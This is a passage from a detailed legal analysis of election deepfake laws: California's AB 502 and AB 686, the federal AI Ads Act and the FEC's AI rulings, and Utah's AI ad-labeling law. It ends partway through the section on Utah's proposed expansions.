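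The groups' argument about republishing relies on a federal appeals court decision against a Maryland law that put disclosure duties on online platforms. That precedent applies only loosely to AB 502, which exempts platforms but not an ordinary person who reposts a video knowing it is fake.

According to the CalMatters transcript of the Senate floor debate, Tony Strickland, a Republican, said that the bill did little for free speech and that the courts would strike it down again. Blakespear did not respond, and the debate ended.

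### Which fakes the law covers

The enrolled text of AB 502, the version that both houses approved, appears on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy (*AB 502*, 2026). Its central rule bars any person, committee or other entity from knowingly distributing, with malice and during the regulated period, an ad or other election communication that contains materially deceptive content on certain subjects. The rule does not forbid making a deepfake without distributing it.

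Like AB 2839, AB 502 covers messages that are not paid ads, such as a fan's unpaid post on X. It also uses the same definition of materially deceptive content, which does not include made-up quotations in plain text.

The law protects four kinds of subject:

- **Candidates** for any federal, state or local office in California, including presidential candidates who will be on the state's ballot, when a fake shows them doing or saying something they did not.
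- **Elected officials**, but only when the fake shows them doing or saying something in connection with a California election.
- **Election officials**, from the secretary of state to a temporary poll worker, with the same condition.
- **Voting machines, ballots, voting sites** and other election equipment, when a fake shows them in a materially false way.

A fake of a candidate or elected official violates the law only if it is "material" to how people decide to vote or to their trust in the election and its result. A fake of an election official or election equipment violates the law only if it is material to that trust.

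AB 502 does not define "material". In fraud cases, a fact is usually material if a reasonable person would think it important to the decision. If judges borrow that meaning, most deepfakes a campaign would bother to make will count as material, including flattering ones. A realistic fake of a candidate pulling a child out of a burning house could win votes, so it would be material. Mendez had read AB 2839 as not covering such fakes. AB 502 therefore applies for a shorter period than AB 2839 but covers a wider range of fakes.

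Malice still means knowing that the content is false or being reckless about whether it is, not spite. This requirement protects people who innocently share a convincing fake, but not satirists, because they know they made their material up.

For the 2026 general election, the regulated period for fakes of candidates, elected officials, election officials and election equipment began on October 4. For fakes of election officials and equipment, it continues until December 11, 38 days after the vote. A fake of a candidate can violate the law by damaging confidence in the outcome of an election, but a fake video of a losing candidate claiming the count was rigged would be legal the day after the election, unless it also misrepresented election officials or equipment.

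### Labels, parody and other exemptions

AB 502's exemption for labeled communications applies only to candidates who portray themselves. A candidate who uses AI to fake a speech she never gave may post it with the words "This video has been manipulated", or with the notice that AB 2355 requires on committees' AI-generated ads. The same label does not exempt a fake of her that her opponent posts. Summaries of AB 502 often get this rule wrong. GovBuddy's, for example, describes an exemption for communications that disclose that they are manipulated or AI-generated.

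The law requires a video's label to stay on screen throughout, contrast with the background and be in Arial Regular type of at least 4 percent of the picture's height or width, whichever is less. On a 1,920-by-1,080-pixel picture, that is about 43 pixels. The label must be in 14-point type on a flyer and 11-point type on an online image, while lettering on a billboard or yard sign must be 5 percent as tall as the ad. An audio clip needs a spoken notice at the beginning and end, and at least every two minutes if it is longer than that. The law also bans removing a required label or knowingly reposting the content without it, and treats either act as evidence of intent to deceive.

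A communication is now exempt if a reasonable person would understand that it was satire or parody, or if it carries a notice, in the same type sizes, saying that the media "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody".

The reasonable-person exemption protects less than it seems to. If reasonable people can tell that a video is a joke, they will rarely mistake it for an authentic record, so it probably isn't materially deceptive content even without the exemption. The exemption could protect a few mixed cases, such as a real-looking clip with an absurd script. It does not protect parody that works by fooling people for a while, which is the kind that most needs protection.

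The satire label could matter much more. AB 2839 exempted content "that constitutes satire or parody" if it had the label. AB 502 exempts materially deceptive content if either a reasonable person would recognize it as satire or parody or it has the label, and the second option doesn't require the content to be satire. Read literally, the law would let a campaign put a one-line satire notice on a fake that is not satire and distribute it the day before the election. A judge might reject that reading because it would defeat most of the law's purpose. But the wording favors the defendant, and courts tend to be wary of interpreting broadly a law that restricts political speech.

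Broadcasters can show a deepfake in news coverage, and newspapers, magazines and news websites can publish one, if they make clear that it is not real. A station paid to air a deepfake is not liable if it has given the advertiser rules consistent with AB 502, or if federal law requires it to run the ad uncensored. Online platforms are also exempt. This exemption, which uses Section 230's definition of a platform, should avoid the conflict that defeated AB 2655, but it also means that nobody can use AB 502 to make X or YouTube take down a deepfake.

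### Who can sue, and what they must prove

Enforcement works through civil lawsuits, and the section sets no fine or jail term. The enrolled text gives the right to sue to a "depicted individual", any candidate or committee participating in the election, and election officials, including the secretary of state. Hilton's campaign could therefore sue over a fake that shows only Becerra, such as a flattering one made by a Becerra supporter. The attorney general is not on the list. Pellerin gave her committee a narrower account, in which only the people depicted in a fake could sue, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 502* (2025) described an earlier version the same way.

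Plaintiffs can ask for an injunction, damages, or both, and courts must give injunction requests priority over most other cases. Plaintiffs have to prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence. A broadcaster or website that did not create the content does not have to pay damages.

The rules on legal costs favor plaintiffs who want a video taken down. If they win an injunction, the court must order the defendant to pay their legal fees. A defendant who defeats such a request can't recover legal fees under this law, although in a suit for damages either side can recover its costs if it wins. A satirist with little money might well delete a video rather than pay to defend it.

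A viewer who is not involved in the election can no longer sue. The legislature removed "recipients" from the list of plaintiffs but left the word's definition, now unused, at the end of the section.

| | AB 2839 (2024) | AB 502 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated period for fakes of candidates and elected officials | 120 days before an election | 30 days before an election |
| Regulated period for fakes of election officials and equipment | 120 days before to 60 days after | 30 days before to 38 days after |
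| Dates for the 2026 general election | From July 6; to January 2, 2027, for officials and equipment | From October 4; to December 11 for officials and equipment |
| Test for fakes of candidates | Reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects | Material to a voter's decisions or to public confidence in the election |
| Test for fakes of election officials and equipment | Reasonably likely to falsely undermine confidence in the outcome | Material to public confidence in the process or outcome |
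| Parody | Exempt only with a satire label | Exempt if a reasonable person would understand it as parody, or with a satire label |
| Minimum label size on video | As large as the largest other text | 4 percent of the picture's height or width, whichever is less |
| Who can sue | Any recipient, candidates and committees in the election, election officials | The person depicted, candidates and committees in the election, election officials |
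| Standard of proof | Clear and convincing evidence | Clear and convincing evidence |

### The older law that still applies

Newsom also signed AB 686, Berman's bill to extend California's 2019 deepfake law, due to expire at the end of 2026, until 2031. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 686* (2026), the law is narrower than AB 502 in most respects. It protects only candidates on the ballot, and only the candidate whose voice or likeness appears can sue. The distributor must have intended to injure the candidate's reputation or deceive voters. Satire is exempt without a label, and other fakes are exempt if they carry a notice saying they have "been manipulated". The regulated period is 60 days.

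The two laws overlap. From September 4 to October 3, 2026, a campaign could distribute a realistic fake of its opponent if it used the required label. From October 4, the label was no longer enough because AB 502 also applied.

AB 686 drew the livelier debate, which CalMatters also transcribed. Carl DeMaio, a Republican assemblymember who had joined the unanimous 2025 vote for AB 502, called Berman's bill the "thin skinned politicians act". He suspected that its targets included Spencer Pratt and mocked the idea that jokes about politicians would need disclaimers in the right font. His complaint about disclaimers applies better to AB 502, since the 2019 law does not require any label on satire.

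Lori Wilson, a Democrat, replied with examples from her own district, where fakes had shown Black women in local office taking money and saying things in council meetings that they never said. She said an average person would have believed them. Neither law clearly covers these fakes, though they are good examples of the harm lawmakers have in mind. The 2019 law would protect the women only if they were on the ballot. AB 502 would protect them as elected officials only in the last 30 days before an election, and only if the fake showed them doing something connected with the election.

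Berman pointed out that nobody had challenged the 2019 law in seven years. He said the First Amendment lets people say what they want, but "it does not give you the right to put your words into my mouth". The lack of a lawsuit is weak evidence that the law is constitutional, because a law that exempts all satire and all labeled fakes may give few people a reason to sue.

### The "machine" ad and a fake confession

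Hilton's campaign released the ad "The People vs The Machine" in July. In it, Newsom operates a robotic Democratic Party machine that picks Xavier Becerra as the next governor, and Newsom tells Becerra he doesn't have to do anything as long as he submits to the machine (*AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns*, The Mercury News, 2026, reprinted in The Spokesman-Review).

AB 2839 was still in the state's code then, and its regulated period had started on July 6. The ad concerned an election, showed a candidate saying things he had not said, and was plainly an attempt to hurt him. But no reasonable person would mistake a robot that selects governors for an authentic record, so the ad was not materially deceptive content and AB 2839 did not forbid it. AB 502 was not yet law, and even if it had been, it would not have covered the ad, which came out more than two months before its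 regulated period.

If Hilton had run the same ad on October 10, it would have fallen within both laws' periods, and the answer would have been the same. AB 502 would also have exempted it as recognizable satire. AB 2355 separately requires a campaign committee to disclose its use of AI, and the ad did so.

Suppose someone had made the same accusation with a shaky, fake phone video in which a lifelike Becerra tells donors at a private dinner that party leaders chose him and that he has promised to change nothing. In July, the text of AB 2839 would have forbidden the video, with or without a label, and any viewer could have sued. The suit would probably have failed, since the judge could have followed Mendez's opinion. AB 502 would allow the video in July. The 2019 law would not apply either, so Becerra would have to rely on something like a defamation claim.

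AB 502 would forbid the clip on October 10 because it looks authentic, it shows a candidate saying something he never said, and many voters would care about it. A "manipulated" label would satisfy the 2019 law but not AB 502. Becerra or another campaign in the race could sue. Malice would be fairly easy to prove against the person who made the clip and much harder to prove against a supporter who shared it because it looked real. The defendant's best defense would be to add a satire label and argue for the literal reading of the exemption.

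The Ossoff deepfake from Georgia shows how hard it would be to judge the cases in between. If a California campaign had animated an opponent's official portrait in the same way in October, the picture would have looked real, but a line about having only seen a farm on Instagram would have sounded like a joke. Whether AB 502 forbade the video would depend on how quickly the judge thought a reasonable viewer would realize it was fake.

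### AB 502 against the 2025 ruling

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses expected a challenge to depend on whether AB 502 is more narrowly tailored than AB 2839. It is clearly narrower in some ways. Mendez had found that the old parody notice would fill the screen on many videos, while the new one would take up a line or two. He had also worried that any viewer could sue, which AB 502 no longer allows. But rival campaigns can still sue over fakes of other people, and they have more reason than the average viewer to harass a critic just before an election. One narrower law that Mendez described would have let only harmed candidates sue.

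AB 502 probably also removes most of the viewpoint discrimination in AB 2839, which punished fakes that hurt a candidate. The new test applies to fakes that help a candidate as well. Challengers could still cite the bill's findings about "false, negative impressions" of candidates as evidence that lawmakers were thinking only of attacks.

This repair could help the state elsewhere in the case. California argued in 2025 that most uses of AB 2839 would be constitutional, and Mendez answered that viewpoint discrimination makes a law unconstitutional in every use. If that reasoning doesn't apply to AB 502, a court would have to weigh the law's lawful uses against its unlawful ones. The clauses on voting sites and election officials would help the state there, because they cover content closer to the lies about when and how to vote that Mendez thought a state could punish. AB 502 also provides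 that these clauses remain in force if a court strikes down the rest.

AB 502 may still be too vague. Mendez thought nobody could predict whether a fake would hurt a candidate. AB 502 does not require that prediction, because a video that moves voters in either direction is material. But the law does not define how important a fake has to be, or to how many voters. Applying the test to almost everything would be the easiest way to make it clear, but it would also make the law broader.

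The shorter period gives California a better argument about timing. A debunking is less likely to reach voters in the last month than in July, and AB 502's findings state that people begin to focus on elections in the final weeks. But Mendez also faulted the state for not exploring alternatives to a ban, and the findings do not mention any attempt to do so.

AB 502 remains legally vulnerable on parody. In 2025, the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff doubted that the new exemption was enough, because the bill still puts conditions on speech that could qualify as satire. Parodists can now leave the label off if they are confident that viewers will get the joke, but otherwise they must add it or risk a lawsuit. Mendez had objected to making comedians explain themselves, even in smaller type. If judges accept the literal reading of the label exemption, the state could argue that AB 502 bans nothing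 and only requires a notice, but it would then have to defend a rule that makes serious speakers call their work satire.

AB 502 still has other defects. It regulates speech based on its subject, so strict scrutiny still applies. It also treats speakers differently, because a candidate may post a labeled deepfake of herself but a critic may not post one of her with the same label.

AB 502 may have made AB 2839's most serious problem worse. Mendez held that a state can generally punish a lie only if it causes a specific harm or brings the liar some gain, as in defamation or fraud. AB 2839 required that harm be likely, while AB 502 requires only that the fake be important to voters. Importance is one part of fraud, but fraud also requires that someone relied on the lie and lost something as a result. The legislature removed "harm" to avoid taking sides, but this moved the law further from the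 kinds of false speech that states may already punish. It could have avoided both problems by limiting the law to fakes that amount to defamation or fraud, but that would add little to what candidates can already sue over.

So Strickland's prediction about the clause on candidates would probably prove correct if Mendez heard the case, but another judge might give more weight to the shorter period.

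### After the signing

It is unclear whether anyone has used or challenged AB 502 in court since September. A campaign could have used it against a fake of a candidate only during the 30 days starting October 4. A challenger would have had to act about as fast as Kohls did in 2024.

AB 502 amends the same section of the Elections Code that the 2025 injunction covers, which may also complicate any new case. The injunction protects only Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert. They could argue that it still protects them from the state, and the state could reply that Mendez has never considered the new text.

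AB 502 has no expiry date and applies before every California election, including local ones. Its constitutionality can therefore come into question again whenever a candidate objects to a video in the last month of a campaign.

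## What would the AI Ads Act change in federal elections?

The AI Ads Act would broaden a federal ban on posing as another campaign so that it applies to anyone. The main part of the current ban applies only to candidates and the people who work for them. The bill probably wouldn't ban most deepfakes, not even the Ossoff clip that Schiff uses as his example, because the offense would still be lying about who is behind a message.

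### The current ban

Congress banned fraudulent misrepresentation in federal campaigns in 1976 and added a provision on fundraising in 2002. The current wording is in the U.S. Code's *Fraudulent misrepresentation of campaign authority* (2021). Under subsection (a), candidates for federal office and their employees and agents may not "fraudulently misrepresent" themselves, or a committee they control, as acting for another candidate or a party on a matter that is "damaging" to that candidate or party. Subsection (b) applies to everyone, but it only bans pretending to act for a candidate or party to ask for money.

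An independent group can therefore publish a fake message from a candidate without violating the ban, as long as it doesn't ask for donations. A scammer can also raise money in the name of a well-known political action committee without violating it, because a committee is neither a candidate nor a party. Other fraud laws may still apply.

The ban covers lies about a message's source because of the words "for or on behalf of". The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law in federal elections, has read those words narrowly for decades. *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey*, by the Republican who chaired the FEC in 2024, collects the precedents. One involved a letter attacking the Democratic opponent of Matta Tuchman, a Republican running for Congress in California in 2000. Tuchman's campaign sent the letter with the letterhead and return address of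 the Orange County Democrats, and only a disclaimer in very small print on the envelope's back flap identified the real sender. The FEC found reason to believe that the campaign had violated the ban.

In 1993, however, the commission found no violation in a satirical mailer from the National Republican Congressional Committee. The mailer falsely attributed statements to a candidate, but a disclaimer identified the sender. In 2014 the FEC also found no violation in a website that attacked a candidate named Aanestad, because nothing on the site suggested that Aanestad was behind it. A federal court in Texas applied the fundraising clause in 2010, ruling against the founder of the "Republican Victory Committee", who had raised nearly $50,000 while falsely claiming to represent the Republican Party.

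### What the FEC decided about AI

In July 2023 Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, asked the FEC for a rule on deepfakes. Under its proposal, a candidate who misrepresented an opponent with deliberately false AI content would violate the ban unless the content carried a clear label. The request drew more than 2,000 comments. On September 19, 2024, the commission voted three to one, with two abstentions, not to start writing a rule, according to *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI* by the AAPC, the political consultants' trade association.

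The commission then approved two documents by five votes to one. The FEC's *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024) is an interpretive rule, which is a form of non-binding guidance. It states that the ban applies whatever technology a person uses, whether AI or a forged signature. The FEC's *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024) rejects the petition and says the commission will apply the ban to specific technologies case by case.

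Neither document answers Public Citizen's question. As The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024) points out, the interpretive rule does not specify whether faking a candidate's words is itself a violation. The month before, the commission's three Republicans, Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor (2024), had written in a draft notice, *REG 2023-02 (Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads)*, that ads which "fabricate statements" by an opponent generally don't violate the law if they properly identify their true source. The final notice left that passage out. Cooksey repeated the point in his own statement, adding that faking an opponent's words is closer to defamation, which is a matter for state courts.

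Public Citizen's *FEC's Spineless 'Compromise' Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable* argues instead that the existing ban fits deepfakes exactly. On this reading, a campaign that makes a deepfake of its opponent talking is speaking "for" the opponent. A 2002 FEC explanation gives this some support. Its example of a violation is a candidate who sends out letters containing damaging statements and fraudulently attributes them to the opponent. A fake video also attributes statements to an opponent. But people who get a forged letter don't know who sent it, while people who watch a video on a rival campaign's account usually know who posted it.

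Cooksey also argued that campaigns had made little use of AI and that the dangers were mostly theoretical. He noted that faked media predates AI, citing the 1950 campaign in which Sen. Joseph McCarthy's staff circulated a composite photo of Sen. Millard Tydings with a former Communist leader and Tydings lost. The 2026 campaigns have weakened his claim that AI is little used, but his argument about the FEC's legal authority doesn't depend on it. Even Public Citizen conceded that the law's narrow reach would keep a new rule from being a "panacea".

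Two Democratic commissioners called the interpretive rule "a small piece of the puzzle" and hoped that Congress would do more (Lindenbaum and Broussard, 2024, *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard*). In December 2024 the FEC unanimously sent Congress 17 recommendations, including one to expand the ban (Garr, 2024, *Commission transmits 2024 legislative recommendations*). Garr's summary doesn't mention AI. The FEC had made a similar recommendation before, asking Congress to cover everyone who claims to act for a candidate or for a "real or fictitious" political committee.

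### The amendments

Schiff introduced the Senate version of the AI Ads Act, S. 5135, on July 27, 2026, according to congressional records. WSJ Free Expression gives the date as July 30, which is when Khanna introduced the House version, H.R. 9985. Schiff's companion bill on paid influencers is the PAID Act.

The full text of the U.S. Congress' *AI Ads Act* takes up three pages and changes the ban as follows:

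| Part of the ban | Wording now | Wording under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who can violate (a) | "No person who is a candidate for Federal office or an employee or agent" of one | "No person" |
| Whom (a) protects from impersonation | "any other candidate or political party", and their employees and agents | "any candidate, political party, or other real or fictitious political committee or organization", and their employees and agents |
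| Harm in (a) | "on a matter which is damaging to such other candidate or political party" | Deleted |
| Who can violate (b), on fundraising | "No person" | No change |
| Whom (b) protects from impersonation | "any candidate or political party", and their employees and agents | The same longer list as in (a) |
| AI, in (a) and (b) | No mention | "including through the use of content generated in whole or in part" with generative AI |

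The AI clause probably changes the least, even though the bill is named after it. The FEC has already said that the ban covers AI, and the word "including" normally introduces an example of something a law already covers. The clause would mainly put the FEC's position into a statute, so future commissioners couldn't abandon it as they could their own guidance.

Extending subsection (a) to any person is a much bigger change. For example, a consultant paid for calls to New Hampshire voters in an AI copy of Joe Biden's voice. Subsection (a) would have covered the consultant only if he had acted as an agent for another candidate, and subsection (b) didn't apply because the calls didn't ask for money. Under the bill, passing the calls off as coming from Biden would be enough for subsection (a) to apply.

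The longer list of victims would close the gap for swindlers who use a political action committee's name. It would also cover invented groups, so a consultant couldn't make AI videos of "members" of a nonexistent veterans' organization and release them as the organization's own ads. The bill doesn't define a "political organization", so it's unclear how far this goes.

If "damaging" were deleted, the government would no longer have to prove a motive. The FEC reads the word to mean that the sender intended to suppress votes for the person being impersonated. Without it, a supporter who circulated a flattering announcement falsely attributed to a candidate's campaign could violate the ban. The new subsection (a) would also cover almost everything in subsection (b), since it would ban impersonation for any purpose, including fundraising.

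### Would it cover the Ossoff clip?

In his op-ed, Schiff left open whether the Ossoff clip is a violation. It already meets most of the elements under current law. Collins was a candidate for federal office, so subsection (a) applied to his campaign. Ossoff was another candidate, the campaign presumably wanted him to lose votes, and the use of AI makes no difference. The element in doubt is whether Collins's campaign pretended to be speaking for Ossoff, and the bill would not change that element.

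So the bill shouldn't change whether the clip is legal. If Public Citizen reads the ban correctly, the clip may already be illegal. Under Cooksey's reading, it would stay legal as long as viewers could tell it came from Collins. Cooksey's reading fits the words better, because a campaign that posts a fake under its own name isn't claiming to work for its opponent. But the Tuchman letter suggests that a campaign can't rely on a disclaimer almost nobody will see. An AI label like the one on the Ossoff clip doesn't settle the matter, because it discloses how the video was made but not who made it.

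Supporters of the bill could argue that Congress must have meant the AI clause to do something, because courts try not to read any part of a statute as having no effect. The heading of the bill's section 2 also describes the use of AI content "as fraudulent misrepresentation", which a judge could take as a sign that lawmakers wanted to ban deepfakes themselves. This argument is reasonable but would probably fail, since headings rarely override the text beneath them. Members of Congress have also written actual bans on deepfakes, with language that the AI Ads Act lacks. Cooksey notes that the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act of 2023 would have prohibited knowingly distributing "materially deceptive" AI-generated audio or video to influence a federal election.

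The bill also wouldn't change the outcome for the other three ads most discussed in the debate. The Pratt and Hilton videos were about races for mayor and governor, which aren't federal races. The daisy remake attacked a federal candidate, and the bill would newly apply to the outside group that released it, but the group didn't pretend that the ad came from Talarico's campaign.

### The critics and Schiff's reply

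WSJ Free Expression quotes three critics of the bill, including Jake Morabito of the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of mostly conservative state legislators. He said the bill could in theory cover "virtually all campaign communications" made with digital tools. The bill's text doesn't support this, because a campaign that uses AI to write a fundraising email and sends it under its own name has not misrepresented whom it speaks for. The bill doesn't define generative AI, but that hardly matters if AI is only one example of how to commit the offense.

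Alex Sharpe of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, objected to the deletion of "damaging", which he said had helped keep the law "tied to fraud". This objection is better, because the Supreme Court's decision in *Alvarez*, on which Mendez relied, usually requires some harm or gain before the government can punish a lie, and the bill removes the explicit reference to harm. The word "fraudulently" would remain, though, so an honest mistake wouldn't be a violation. The government would also have a decent reply, because the lead opinion in *Alvarez* was favorable to laws against impersonating officials or falsely claiming to speak for the government. Posing as a campaign is more like those lies than like a false claim about a medal. The bill therefore seems more likely to survive in court than AB 2839 was, at least on the narrow reading.

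John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, said the bill risks restricting speech at the core of the First Amendment if it bans satire in which AI actors impersonate candidates. The bill has no exception for satire and depends on the word "fraudulently" to protect it. That should be enough to protect the Batman example, and the FEC's decision on the 1993 mailer would also help satirists. The Kamala Harris parody would be harder to protect because it takes the form of a Harris campaign ad. Its maker, Christopher Kohls, wasn't a candidate, so the current subsection (a) doesn't bind him, but the bill's version would. The word "parody" in the title would make it difficult to prove that Kohls meant to deceive anyone, but someone who deliberately passed the video off as a real Harris ad would not have that defense.

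In an op-ed his office published, Sen. Adam Schiff responds to such worries by saying that parody would remain legal. He argues that the Hilton and Pratt videos don't pose as opponents' ads or as real footage. The first reason comes from the statute, but the second doesn't, since neither the current law nor the bill mentions footage. If Schiff thinks that realistic footage is enough for a violation, that would explain why he thinks the Ossoff clip might be one, but the bill doesn't set that standard.

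His allies have described the bill even more broadly. In the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Sen. Schiff, Rep. Khanna Reintroduce Landmark Bill* (2026), Khanna presents it as a ban on AI-generated content that "deceives the public about candidates or elections". Anyone who believed that description would have good reason to worry that the bill would ban satire and exaggeration. In much of the dispute, critics and supporters both overestimate what the bill would do.

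### Labels instead of a ban

A second House bill takes the other approach. According to its official title, the U.S. Congress' *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026* (2026) would require political ads to include a statement if generative AI produced any of their images, audio or video. Rep. Joseph Morelle, a New York Democrat, and four other Democrats introduced the bill, H.R. 9922, on July 23, four days before Schiff's bill.

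This would affect many more ads than the AI Ads Act, but it wouldn't ban any of them. The Ossoff clip, the daisy remake and Paxton's "King James" would all need a label, and Jasmine Crockett's AI-enlarged crowd might need one too. The title describes the covered content as "substantially generated" by AI, which could exclude minor edits, though it is hard to say whether enlarging a crowd would count as one.

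Federal campaign ads must already name their sponsors, and the Supreme Court upheld such disclaimers in *Citizens United* (2010). Cooksey cites that case for the idea that disclosure restricts speech less than a ban does. An AI label is harder to defend than a sponsor's name because it tells viewers how an ad was made, and a court might ask why they need to know that a harmless background was generated by AI. Mendez refused to apply the milder test for campaign disclosures to labels on satire.

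### State laws in federal races

Without a federal rule on deepfakes, candidates for Congress have to rely on state law. AB 502 covers fakes of federal candidates in California. But the Federal Election Campaign Act, which contains the ban on impersonation, also has a clause that overrides state law on federal elections. The FEC and the courts have generally taken this clause to cover campaign finance, including how committees register, what they disclose, and how much they raise and spend, though a literal reading would leave states almost nothing to regulate. States can still punish election fraud, and their defamation laws still apply to federal candidates.

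A prohibition law like AB 502 looks fairly safe under that reading. If Cooksey is right that faking an opponent's words is outside federal campaign law and closer to defamation, states can regulate it, subject to the First Amendment. Disclosure laws are more open to challenge, because federal law already prescribes what many campaign ads must disclose. In 2012 the FEC advised that New Hampshire could not impose its own disclaimer rule on certain polling calls made for federal campaigns. A campaign could argue that a state's AI label is the same kind of rule. The state could answer that an AI label concerns deception, not money.

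New federal laws could make state rules easier to challenge. The AI Ads Act has no clause that preserves state deepfake laws. On the narrow reading, it wouldn't need one because it would deal with a different offense. If a court decided that the Act did regulate deepfakes, campaigns would have a better argument that it displaced state laws in federal races. A federal labeling law such as H.R. 9922 would strengthen the case against state labeling requirements even more, unless it explicitly let states keep them.

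A separate federal law, the Communications Act, bars radio and television stations from censoring ads in which a legally qualified candidate appears, and requires them to give candidates for federal office reasonable access to airtime. Congress did not want the companies that hold scarce broadcasting licenses to decide what voters could hear from candidates. In 1959 the Supreme Court held that people can't sue a station for defamation over such an ad, because the station can't cut it.

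Paxton appears in "King James" to approve the message, so a Texas station that sold his campaign airtime could not have refused the ad over its fake monologue, and a state could not have made the station cut the monologue. A state could still pursue the candidate, because the rule protects only the station. The rule doesn't apply to ads from outside groups, so stations were free to reject the daisy remake. It also doesn't apply to social media. AB 502's exemption for broadcasters takes account of this rule.

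### Attempts to override state AI laws

Some federal politicians want to limit state regulation of AI in general. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed that part by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and officials to draft a federal law to override them. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and Congress does not appear to have passed such a federal law by early December 2026.

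The campaign against state AI laws has focused on rules for the companies that develop and sell AI, while election deepfake laws mostly regulate people who distribute ads. Still, a federal override of any state law regulating AI could cover some of them, depending on its exceptions. The 2025 order listed a few subjects that the draft law should leave to the states, such as child safety, but elections were not on the list. States with laws against all digitally faked media, such as California, could argue that those laws don't regulate AI as such. That argument would be harder to make for a law that requires a label only on AI-generated content.

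### Prospects in the new Congress

None of the bills appears to have left committee by early December 2026. PolicySoup's *H.R. 9985 (119th) Bill Overview* lists Khanna's bill as referred to the Committee on House Administration, which also has H.R. 9922. All of the bills will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Democrats will then control both houses. Morelle has been the senior Democrat on the House Administration Committee, so his labeling bill should at least get a hearing. The Senate is a bigger obstacle, since most bills need 60 votes there, and Trump would have to sign anything that passed. The sponsors named on these bills are all Democrats, while Republicans paid for most of the AI ads. In the summer of 2024, when Democrats also ran the Senate, a Senate committee approved a series of bipartisan AI bills that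 gave Lindenbaum and Broussard hope. None of them became law.

The AI Ads Act might not be enforced even if it passed. The FEC lost its quorum in the spring of 2025 and could not approve enforcement actions at any point in the 2026 general election campaign. The Justice Department can still bring criminal cases, as Garrett (2025) explains in a report for Congress, but Schiff expects his bill to be enforced through civil proceedings. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* that the FEC has a backlog of more than 300 cases, nearly a third of them close to the five-year legal deadline.

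On December 1 a Senate committee approved two Republican nominees to the FEC, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, and the full Senate seems likely to confirm them before Democrats take over. They would join two Democrats. Because the FEC needs four votes to pursue a case, any one of the four commissioners could block action over a deepfake.

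## What does Utah's law require now, and what do its lawmakers want to add?

Utah requires labels on AI-generated ads but doesn't ban any of them. In August 2026, state senator Heidi Balderree proposed making it a crime to distribute certain realistic AI fakes in the 45 days before an election. Campaigns could still use AI for anything that doesn't look real, and for labeled deepfakes before that period.

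### The 2024 labeling law

Utah's current rule comes from S.B. 131, which Sen. Wayne Harper sponsored in 2024. Harper told KSL NewsRadio that, in an election year, it was important that "what is being presented is accurate". The rule took effect on May 1, 2024, as section 20A-11-1104 of the Utah Code, and its final text is in the Utah Legislature's *Disclosure of synthetic media* (2024).

The section applies to audio or visual messages that are intended to influence a vote on a candidate or ballot proposition in Utah and that contain "synthetic media", meaning audio, images or video that generative AI "substantially produced". It covers these messages only if a candidate's committee, a political action committee, a ballot measure committee or a party paid for them, or if someone else paid with a political contribution.

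None of these conditions concerns deception, so the law regulates AI-generated ads in general rather than deepfakes specifically. It has no exemption for satire and applies all year, so Steve Hilton's ad about a robotic party machine would have needed a label whenever it ran in a Utah race. A realistic fake that an editor made by hand would not need one. Neither would the video of Spencer Pratt as Batman, if his campaign didn't commission it, as it said, and no other committee paid for it.

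The law sets the exact wording of each label:

| Type of ad | Required words | Placement |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | "Contains content generated by AI" | Spoken at the beginning and end |
| Video with AI-generated pictures but real sound | "This video content generated by AI" | On screen throughout the AI-generated part |
| Still image | "This image generated by AI" | On the image |
| Video with AI-generated sound but real pictures | "This audio content generated by AI" | On screen throughout the AI-generated part |
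| AI-generated pictures and sound | "This content generated by AI" | On screen throughout the AI-generated part |

Utah only requires the label's text to be legible, while California's AB 502 even specifies the typeface. Utah's label also doesn't tell viewers whether the events in an ad happened, since the same five words would appear on a fake confession and on a cartoon with a synthetic narrator.

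Online ads must also carry a tamper-evident digital record of who created the content, who edited it and how they used generative AI. The record has to follow an open industry standard. Journalists or platforms with the right software could check it, but most voters would never see it.

Enforcement looks weak. "A person" may sue whoever made or paid for the content, and the court may impose a penalty of up to $1,000 for each violation. The section doesn't limit lawsuits to candidates or assign enforcement to any agency. It also doesn't mention injunctions or legal fees, so a plaintiff could easily spend more on a lawyer than the defendant would pay in penalties. It's unclear whether an ad that airs 50 times counts as one violation or 50.

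A competing bill by Rep. Ariel Defay, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Advertising* (2024), would have made it a crime to leave out the disclaimer, but it died at the end of the session. S.B. 131's one provision on criminal law lets judges treat the use of AI as an aggravating factor in sentencing. That doesn't increase the penalty for a missing disclaimer, because leaving one out isn't a crime.

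The law's limits became clear within weeks. Just before the June 2024 primary, an anonymous account on X posted a fake video in which Gov. Spencer Cox appeared to spread false information about how he had gathered signatures to get on the ballot. KSL's *AI Revolution* reports that the new law didn't stop whoever was responsible. Even if someone had identified the video's maker, the law would have applied only if the video had been paid for by a committee or with a political contribution.

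### How a study of labels led to a proposed ban

The first attempt to expand the law came in February 2026, when Rep. Rosalba Dominguez introduced H.B. 504, the Utah Legislature's *Political Advertising Modifications* (2026). It would have required a label on flyers, mailers and other printed ads with AI-generated pictures. According to an AI-written summary of the hearing, Citizen Portal's *Panel holds bill that would require AI disclosure on printed political ads* (2026), Dominguez was worried that AI had given different campaigns very similar branding, which could confuse voters. The committee held the bill, and it did not pass.

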